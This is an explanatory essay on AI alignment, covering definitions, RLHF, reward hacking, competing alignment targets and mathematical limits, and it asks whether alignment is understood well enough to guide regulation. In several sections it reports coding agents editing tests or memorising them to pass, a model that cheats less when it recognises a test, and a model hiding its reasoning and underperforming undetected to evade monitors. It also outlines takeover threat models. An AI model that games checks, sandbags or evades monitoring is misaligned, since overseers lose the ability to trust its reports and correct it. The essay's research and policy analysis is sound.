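# AI alignment as a research problem, and whether it is understood well enough to guide regulation

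## What alignment means and how AI models are trained

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what people want, or what is good for them, and of knowing that they do. A system is aligned when its behavior or goals match a chosen human target, and misaligned when they depart from it. This alignment target may be an instruction, intention, preference, interest or value, but researchers most often mean whatever the system's developers and users intend. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found their definitions diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

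Misalignment is different from harm because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out. If people can call any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, then misalignment explains every failure and no observation could count against it. Großmann borrows a remedy from negligence law, where courts judge an act by what a person could have known at the time. Researchers should similarly set the target in advance, then compare the system's behaviour with it.

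The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who helped found the study of automatic control, raised this concern in 1960, before alignment was a research field. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that reviewed past games, adjusted the weight they gave each feature of a position, and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that machines can exceed their designers' understanding, and that human criticism of a fast machine may come long after it could help. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity. The factory works as programmed, but its owner may go bankrupt on a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time must make certain that "the purpose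 put into the machine" is the one they want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". A wrong purpose does limited damage while someone can see what the machine is doing and stop it, so alignment research covers checking and correcting machines as well as choosing their purpose.

### How developers make a language model

Wiener's factory owner wrote the purpose into the program, but a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its behaviour from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training for policymakers.

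In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers collect and filter a huge amount of text. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. It predicts each word from the words before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models also reproduce the misinformation and abuse in their training data.

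Alignment training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with imitation. People write good replies to sample requests, and the model learns to predict them, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that safety, politeness and tone are hard to reduce to a single correct reply that a model could copy.

Ratings help here, because a person who could not write the ideal reply can often tell which of two replies is better. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant way of closing the gap between a pre-trained model and an aligned one. In outline:

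1. The model writes two or more replies to the same request.
2. Human annotators mark the reply they prefer.
3. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. It takes in a reply and puts out a score.
4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards replies that score higher.

The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Developers usually fit it by assuming that if reply A has the score *a* and reply B the score *b*, the chance that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give each reply an even chance, and a two-point lead gives A a chance of about 88%. Developers then look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. When they train the language model against these scores, they commonly subtract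 a penalty for drifting far from the starting point, since scores are less trustworthy for replies unlike any that annotators compared. Annotators never see most of the replies that this training rewards.

Written principles can replace part of the annotators' work. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model compares replies with a list of principles, and its judgments become the training feedback. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a specification document of this kind, called a constitution, that describes how its models should act. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage from the constitution in which Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

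For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program instead of opinions. The program checks the answer or runs the code, and the result is the reward. According to *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), demonstrations teach form, preference ratings teach taste, and a checking program teaches judgment.

Developers train current models with a mixture of these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists web text, public and private datasets and text from other models as training data, and describes post-training towards the values in the constitution. Crowd workers help improve the company's models by choosing between replies and trying to provoke bad ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also mentions alignment improvements at stages ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to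 the grading in reinforcement learning.

Developers then build the finished model into a product. For a chatbot, they add an interface, web access and filters that block some requests and replies. For an agent, they add tools such as a browser or a command line, and software that lets the model pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. The product people use therefore differs from the model alone. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and both are the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

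### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a faulty program and tells it to make the program's tests pass. The tests are short pieces of code that run the program and compare its results with the correct ones. The agent can make them pass by repairing the fault or by editing the test files to change which results count as correct.

Developers train agents on tasks much like this one. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how these tasks are usually built. Developers take a real repair from a public software project, return the project to its state before the repair, give the agent a description of the fault, and run hidden tests on the code it submits. The agent earns the reward if its code passes, but passing is only a proxy for a correct repair. An agent can also pass by modifying or deleting tests, writing special cases for the inputs that the tests use,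 or making the program exit early with a success signal. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure.

The example raises four questions, and most technical work on alignment belongs under one of them.

*What should the target be?* The same edit can agree with one target and violate another, so calling it misaligned requires specifying the target. The literal instruction allows the agent to change a test, but the programmer's intention forbids it unless the test was wrong, in which case the programmer may want that change. If the program exists to defraud its customers, a target that includes their interests would require the agent to decline the job.

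Even if developers choose the programmer's intention as the target, training may not instil it. The reward still comes from the test result, so training strengthens whatever behaviour produced a pass, honest or not. Locking the test files prevents agents from altering them, but agents can still cheat in other ways. *SpecBench* (2026) records agents that memorised the visible tests in lookup tables instead of writing the real program. An agent that left the tests alone in every training task may also still alter them in a company's own code, where the files, permissions and pressures differ. Whether behaviour learned in training carries over to new settings is the problem of generalisation.

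A test result shows that a patch passes, but, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) stresses, it does not show that the agent produced the patch legitimately. Checking that requires reading the record of the agent's steps, or setting up a task with a tempting shortcut and counting how often the agent takes it. The second method can mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and compared the models on a single task, and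 peralice calls the findings tentative, but they show how a good test score could make a model look better behaved than it is.

Alignment can be harder to check in more capable systems and harder to ensure in groups of them. A reviewer can read a ten-line patch but not everything that a fast agent writes in a day, and may not recognise a trick used by a skilled agent. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, because the newer model has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When one agent writes a program and another writes the tests, both can follow their instructions and the tests can still miss the program's worst fault. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that good conduct by each agent does not guarantee good results from the group.

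### Lack of ability and misalignment

The coding agent may fail because it lacks the skill to fix the program. It looks for the fault, misses it and returns a program that still does not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats flawed code, fabricated information and misleading advice as reliability problems, and many of these come from a lack of skill. The agent is misaligned if it could have repaired the program but changed the tests instead. A programmer can often tell the two cases apart by locking the test files and running the task again. If the agent then repairs the program, it had the skill to do so the first time.

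The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More training on programming should help an agent that lacks skill, but it will not necessarily stop an agent from taking shortcuts, and it may help the agent find shortcuts that a less skilled one would have missed.

Many real failures involve both inability and misalignment. An agent that can't find a bug and alters a test to make the work look finished has failed through inability, but also through misalignment, because it could have reported that it was stuck. The benchmark ImpossibleBench tests for this behavior with programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. According to the summary in *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models, the most capable of their time, often pass them anyway. A model can also appear less capable than it is. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations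 without being detected.

### What "understood well enough" could mean

Regulators cannot avoid a decision by waiting until every question about the coding agent is answered, because waiting is itself a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may introduce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed. Whether alignment is understood well enough to guide regulators depends on the kind of understanding each rule requires.

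One kind of understanding is a definition that people can test. Two inspectors who read the same record of the agent's work should agree on whether it departed from its target. "Do not edit test files without permission" nearly meets this standard, while "act in the user's interest" falls far short. Another kind is a training method that reliably produces agents that repair the program, including in settings that were not part of training.

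Measuring alignment reliably is a separate problem from achieving it. A developer might have a good alignment method but be unable to prove that it works, or have an accurate test but be unable to fix the problems it finds. The international report describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Stricter standards make measurement harder. To show with 95% confidence that an agent tampers with its tests in fewer than one task in a million, an examiner would need about three million independent trials with no cases of tampering, and the trials would count only if the agent behaved in them as it does in actual use.

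The last is a sound estimate of how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be. Developers already publish such estimates, mostly as verbal ratings. In its case on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on claims such as that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic then reported in September 2026 that it had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. The change shows that the estimate rose but not by how much, and a regulator who wants to weigh the cost of a rule against the harm it prevents would need something nearer to a probability.

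Different rules depend on different kinds of this understanding. A process rule, which requires a procedure such as testing or incident reporting without prescribing the result, can work with little more than a usable definition of what developers must report, and the reports may supply measurements that nobody has yet. An outcome rule, which requires a system to reach a stated level of safety, is only as good as the method for measuring that safety. A legislature that prescribes a training method needs to know that the method works, or it may lock in a poor one. Courts that assign liability after an accident need a target set beforehand, for the reason Großmann takes from negligence law. A limit on building more capable models rests mainly on the estimate of risk, and its supporters can cite the lack of a working method or a reliable measurement as a reason for it.

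## Competing definitions of alignment

A regulator who wants a definition of alignment that inspectors can test will find many candidates. Philosophers and computer scientists compare them by conceptual analysis, which means stating each definition precisely, applying it to cases, and checking whether it gives a clear answer and whether rival definitions give the same one. One well-chosen case can show that two definitions conflict, but not how often the conflict arises in practice or how much harm it does.

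### One request, five targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguished five things an AI system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Gabriel also split preferences into those people reveal by their behaviour and those they would have if they were rational and informed.

Suppose a man who is behind with his rent tells an AI agent, "Get me a £2,000 loan today." The agent can see his bank account, which shows regular payments to betting sites. What the agent should do depends on what it is supposed to be aligned with.

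| Target | What the agent follows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he told it to do | Takes the first loan that pays out today, at a ruinous rate of interest |
| Intentions | What he meant | Looks for a loan he can repay, because he wants to keep his home |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Borrows the money and leaves some of it for betting |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Asks his employer for an advance on his wages, an option he did not know about |
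| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Contacts a debt adviser and blocks the betting sites |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | Refuses to overstate his income on the form, even to get him a cheaper loan |

Gabriel finds problems with all of these definitions. Following instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Intentions are a better guide, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. An agent that works faster than people can direct it will also meet situations nobody has formed an intention about.

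An agent can observe revealed preferences, but many different goals could explain the same behaviour. For example, a man may bet because he enjoys it or because he is addicted. Past choices are also a poor guide to what people want in emergencies, and people who have lived with deprivation may have learned to want less than they deserve. Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors but not harmful aims, because a well-informed and logical person can still want to hurt himself or others.

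People disagree less about interests, since most accept that health, security and friendship make a person's life better. Yet an agent that served only its user's interests might steal for him. Gabriel therefore favours values, written as principles that can combine the other targets. One principle might be that the agent follows the user's wishes unless doing so would harm someone else. Someone still has to choose the principles, and people would choose different ones. In a community whose religion forbids charging interest, the agent might refuse to arrange the loan.

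Most of these targets concern one person and one agent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider the goals and well-being of other people, here including the landlord and the lender. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated. An agent that arranges loans might then have duties like those of a human broker, regardless of what its user's past behaviour suggested he wanted.

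Many researchers have not explicitly chosen among these targets. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not identify whose values the system should follow. These figures are rough, because pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The search also started from four influential papers, most of them about training on human preferences, which probably raised the share of papers that rely on preferences.

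### Three concepts under one word

Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to align. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, separates three concepts by what must be aligned and what it must be aligned to.

Under the concept called task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. The goal is to make behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks match the developers' intentions. Alignment in this sense includes training a chatbot to follow instructions, reducing its hallucinations (false statements that it presents as facts), and teaching a coding agent to program better. The concept therefore does not distinguish misalignment from lack of skill.

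Social judiciousness concerns AI systems in the settings where people use them. By this definition, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, as judged by a moral or social standard from outside the system. A program that recommends videos may maximise clicks as its designers wished and still be misaligned because it makes people addicted or polarised. Jha and colleagues trace such failures to two sources, which need different remedies. One is biased, unrepresentative or unreliable training data, as when face-recognition software learns from too few dark-skinned faces. The other is powerful or malicious people who use AI for their own ends.

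The last concept, takeover avoidance, comes from research on future systems that are more capable than people. Such a system might pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, hide this while people can still interfere, and act on it once they cannot. Alignment in this sense concerns the outcome that the system steers towards, and any outcome that does not involve a takeover counts as aligned. Jha and colleagues define misalignment here as optimising for undesirable effects in the real world. That definition is broader than takeover avoidance, since it would also cover a small program that looks for ways to defraud pensioners.

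The phrase "AI alignment" was first used for this last concept, in papers from around 2016. *Desired behaviors* traces the word "alignment" from the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which concerned highly autonomous systems, to the training of language models. By 2022, researchers at OpenAI were using it in discussing models that made up facts, wrote toxic text or ignored instructions.

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one meaning of alignment does not always help the others, and hallucination is their main example. A model that makes fewer factual errors does its tasks better and spreads less misinformation, so it improves on task reliability and social judiciousness. But it may also understand its own situation more accurately, which could help it deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform in a test if it has harmful goals. Someone worried about AI takeover might therefore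 want extra safeguards before accepting the improvement.

Conflicts can also arise because it is easier to check that a system does one wanted thing than that it avoids every unwanted one. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, for instance, hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people. Developers can make a model better at mathematics and find that it also hallucinates more. Training a model's written reasoning to look inoffensive can also teach the model to hide its intentions.

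Jha and colleagues argue that these disagreements are not only about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who ignore the danger must think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts. The three aims may still rarely conflict in practice, and Jha and colleagues concede that filtering training data and having outsiders test models can serve all of them. They show that the concepts can conflict but do not measure the size of the conflict. For example, they leave to future experiments the question of how much a model's ability to scheme increases for a given reduction in hallucinations.

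### Alignment as a process and as delegation

Each of these definitions describes a state that a system is either in or not in. McKinlay and colleagues drew a different kind of definition from the 172 papers they reviewed. A single reader tagged passages by subject and grouped the tags into six themes:

- the motives for alignment research and the approaches to it
- the challenges
- values themselves
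- how people and machines learn and decide
- how they work together
- how developers design aligned systems

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. Its aim is to express abstract values and apply them in varied contexts, even though both people and agents have limited understanding and different groups make conflicting demands.

On this view, a system can pass every check at its release and later become misaligned because its users or their values change. A system also does not have to suit everyone, but deciding which misalignment is acceptable is a value judgment. McKinlay and colleagues think it is acceptable for an image generator to make art that some people dislike, but not for a sentencing tool to give one group harsher prison terms.

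The review's search ended in November 2023, before most of today's agents existed, and covered only papers in English. The reader coded just 85 of the papers in full, after setting aside those on governance or on a single value. The resulting definition is so broad that an inspector could hardly use it to decide whether a developer had failed. The review also found that researchers struggle to compare their methods because most of them invent their own test scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to learn to throw rubbish into a bin instead of into another agent's path, which tests whether the agent follows a rule but involves no real conflict of values.

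*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies economists' account of delegation to AI. In that account, a principal hands a task to an agent, who may do something the principal would not want, either because their goals differ or because the principal cannot see what the agent is doing. The paper identifies three sources of misalignment in AI, which can occur separately or make each other worse.

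Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, shows all three:

- *Objectives.* The police want less crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where officers have patrolled as well as where people have broken the law. More patrols produce more arrests, and these lead the software to recommend still more patrols.
- *Information.* The people it affects cannot inspect the software or its data, and even its operators may not understand its forecasts.
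- *Principals.* The police department and the residents of a heavily patrolled district may want different things from it.

Correcting one of these does not correct the others. Giving residents a say would widen the group whose goals count, but it would also make the software's objective harder to write. LaCroix concludes that anyone who asks whether a system is aligned should also ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. These questions get harder as a system takes on more tasks and affects more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has one well-defined job and few people have a direct stake in it.

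LaCroix also makes a stronger claim, that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, because if researchers could measure the gap between a proxy and the true goal, they could use that measurement to build a better proxy. This is an argument against any single score for alignment with something like justice. Researchers can still measure particular departures from intended behavior, such as how often an agent edits test files without permission. A law can avoid much of the difficulty by specifying the departure it forbids.

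### Is alignment well defined at all?

Großmann takes disagreements like these as evidence that alignment is not well defined, and gives three main reasons.

People can reconstruct intentions after the event, because "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers would have been delighted. If Transformers later caused great harm, a judge who looked only at consequences could call the original system misaligned, and there is no rule for how long the judge should wait before deciding.

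Values also conflict, and mathematicians have proved that no method of combining many people's preferences can meet every reasonable requirement. Even a modest goal such as removing bias requires a choice. To remove gender stereotypes from a language system, researchers deleted its link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to decide that the first link was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

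Using AI can change the values people judge it by. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". If years of talking to AI systems made people more willing to let them act on their own, a system that would once have seemed misaligned could become acceptable without behaving any differently.

These reasons differ in strength. Developers can answer the problem of hindsight by writing the target down in advance, as Großmann recommends. The conflict of values shows that there is no uniquely correct target, but people can understand a target without agreeing with it, as they do with speed limits. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. Target shift is harder to deal with, because a fixed target goes out of date and a target based on current public opinion will reflect any influence AI has had on that opinion. The reasons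 therefore make a strong case against using "human values" as a legal standard, but only a weak one against using a specific written target.

### Principles from a fair process

People who disagree about values might still agree on a way of choosing principles. In their 2025 article *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, also at Google, developed this idea. In a talk with the same title, Gabriel (2025) argued that two common targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance to a system that works in many fields and affects many parties. He added that they also lack the right kind of justification, because they ignore the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects. He concluded that in a society whose members hold different beliefs, the target should be principles that result from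 a fair process.

Gabriel described three candidates for such a process in 2020. One is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as basic human rights. A review of 84 sets of AI guidelines found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles require, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in writing them.

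Another candidate borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel expects they would choose safety and probably human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. The remaining candidate combines people's actual views, by calculation or by discussion and voting.

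Großmann replies that this is more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but that it moves the problem "from finding the right values to defining a fair process". LaCroix adds that agreement on a process would settle only who decides. The software might still follow a poor proxy, and the people affected might still be unable to inspect it. People with more money and expertise would probably also have more influence over the process.

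Asking the public to write principles for AI still leaves much work to do. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one such exercise, in which one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Even a consistent list would leave decisions to be made. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not determine how to apply them to a particular case. For example, "Do not help users harm themselves" does not settle whether an AI agent should arrange a £2,000 loan.

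Großmann is right that the problem moves, but the new problem is more familiar. Legislatures and courts make binding decisions for people who disagree with one another, many of whom also doubt that the procedures are fair. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* takes public health officials as a model. People usually have reason to accept these officials' contested decisions, because elected bodies oversee the officials, who can give reasons that others may challenge. AI developers rarely work under such conditions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) finds that few current training methods allow meaningful public participation.

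Developers might try to simulate the public instead, by having a model anticipate the objections of everyone a decision affects. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that current simulations fall short on ethically contested questions. Even an accurate simulation might not win people's acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) points to social media as evidence that people can reject a system's authority even when it improves outcomes for them.

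### Power and profit

Some critics think the word "alignment" leaves too much out. An article in The Conversation, written as Britain prepared to host an AI safety summit, argues that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count. In its view, this framing also presents AI companies as protecting the public from rogue machines, when the same companies build and profit from those machines. The article proposes starting instead with exploited workers, misused data, surveillance and environmental damage, and having democratic institutions set the rules.

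LaCroix describes power partly as control over information. Developers know how they built a system and what data they used, while the people it affects usually cannot inspect it, challenge its decisions or influence its goals. The gap widens as models grow, because fewer organisations have the expertise and computing power to examine them. In the loan example, the company behind the agent might earn a commission from lenders. An agent that recommended the loan most profitable for the company would then be aligned with the company but misaligned with the man who asked for help.

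The word also has commercial uses. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives based on the company's claim that its method aligned the models with values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method. They also quote a critic who calls some alignment work "product development in disguise".

The complaint about who chooses the target is sound, and it applies most directly to social judiciousness. It gives less support to the claim that the technical work is a distraction. A public assembly that wrote perfect principles for the loan agent would still need a training method that made the agent follow them and a way to test whether it did. The article in The Conversation also treats the danger of takeover as speculation. Whether that is right depends on evidence about AI systems, not on who profits from the worry.

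### What a duty to be "aligned" would require

Suppose a law says only, "Developers must ensure that their AI systems are aligned." Such a law is plausible, since the EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" and, as Jha and colleagues point out, its auditing provisions do not separate the three concepts.

If a court read the law as requiring task reliability, a system would have to do what its developer intends. Inspectors could ask for the developer's specification and measure how often the system departs from it. This would protect customers from faulty products but not from the developer's aims. The loan agent would comply if it filled in every form correctly, even if its developer had designed it to steer poor tenants towards expensive loans.

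A duty of social judiciousness would forbid the agent from creating or worsening undesirable trends. The legislature would first have to name these trends, such as rising household debt or a higher rate of refusals for one ethnic group. Much of the evidence would come from records of actual use, and a bank that deployed the agent might share responsibility with its developer. An agent that steered tenants towards expensive loans could now break the law, and so could an honest agent that worked as intended but made borrowing so easy that thousands of people took on debts they could not repay.

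A duty of takeover avoidance would forbid systems that pursue goals against human interests and could escape human control. An agent that unfairly refused loans to one ethnic group might still comply. Inspectors could not wait for a takeover to prove a violation, so they would look for warning signs, such as a system that can copy itself to other computers or regularly underperforms in tests. A developer that reduced its model's factual errors might have to strengthen its safeguards before release, although the same change would help it comply with a duty of task reliability. If the law did not specify the duty, an auditor could spend months checking a powerful model for racial bias without testing whether it could copy itself.

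## What mathematical results show

Once developers or legislators have chosen a target, someone has to build a system that meets it and show that it does. Mathematics can establish limits on both tasks, because a theorem covers every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. How well a theorem applies to real AI systems depends on how closely they fit those assumptions.

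### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical definition of this problem. It compares a true reward, which scores an agent's behaviour by what people want, with a proxy reward, which scores it by what training measures. The two are "hackable" if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

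In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy leaves out some rooms.

| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen nine days in ten, otherwise nothing | 1.8 (average) | 0 | 0.9 (average) |

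The attic-only proxy is hackable, because it ranks one clean room above two. The other proxy is safe as long as the robot does the same thing every day. If the robot can also act at random, as in the last row, that proxy is hackable too, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1) above a routine (0.9) that is better for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose freely among all random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores everything the same. Restricting the agent to behaviour that scores well on the proxy does not change this result. If the agent instead chooses from a finite list of behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions.

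The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. Its definition of hackability is also strict. A dishwashing robot counts as hackable if it could leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change instead, even though that poses little danger. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which a proxy that tracks the true reward at the start of training is hackable only if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable by this definition.

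### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured Goodhart's law in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As they optimised harder, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

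For the method that picks the best of *n* replies, the gain in gold score fits the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the choice of replies has moved from the original model's. (It is the square root of a standard statistical quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.) The constant *α* describes the early gain, and *β* describes how quickly further optimisation spoils it. With the made-up values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. At *d* = 4 it has dropped to 0.8, and at *d* = 5 it is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A similar formula fits reinforcement learning.

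Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, and later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. If one reply in 10,000 earns a mistaken score of a million, the average score rises by 100 while the other 9,999 replies stay the same. When such errors are common enough, a model can reach any proxy score with almost no drift penalty and without becoming more useful.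 When extreme errors are very rare and unrelated to true quality, a weaker penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Extreme errors seemed to be that rare in the two open reward models Kwa and colleagues tested, but the researchers doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of human feedback. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimising further than the data supports is therefore useless or harmful, and extra data helps very slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the peak scores closely, although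 a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy model. A 70-billion-weight model again stood in for people, so nobody has yet confirmed the law with human raters.

One result about proxies concerns agents far more capable than today's. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The paper compares a robot that moves at random, and so falls over and does no harm, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward, and so may rearrange the world into something people could not live in. Limiting an agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

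The model assumes that the agent maximises its proxy perfectly and that the objective stays fixed. Today's developers can usually correct an objective when they notice reward hacking, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most recorded cases have been benign. Their result is a reason to keep objectives correctable, but it does not show how close any existing system is to the danger.

### Combining many people's preferences

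The cleaning robot had one owner, but a chatbot has many annotators, who may disagree. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three replies to a question about a dangerous dose of a medicine.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full answer | Answer with warnings | Refusal |
| 2 | Answer with warnings | Refusal | Full answer |
| 3 | Refusal | Full answer | Answer with warnings |

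Whichever response the chatbot gives, two-thirds of the annotators would prefer a different one. Two-thirds prefer a full answer to one with warnings, two-thirds prefer an answer with warnings to a refusal, and two-thirds prefer a refusal to a full answer.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule entirely avoids such difficulties. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two. Then the rule must always follow a single person, whatever everyone else wants.

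Großmann cites two works that apply such results to AI. In 2018, Eckersley used impossibility theorems to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. The theorems come from ethics as well as voting, and some concern what makes an outcome good for a whole population. In 2024, Ge and colleagues showed that standard methods of turning people's preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency rules.

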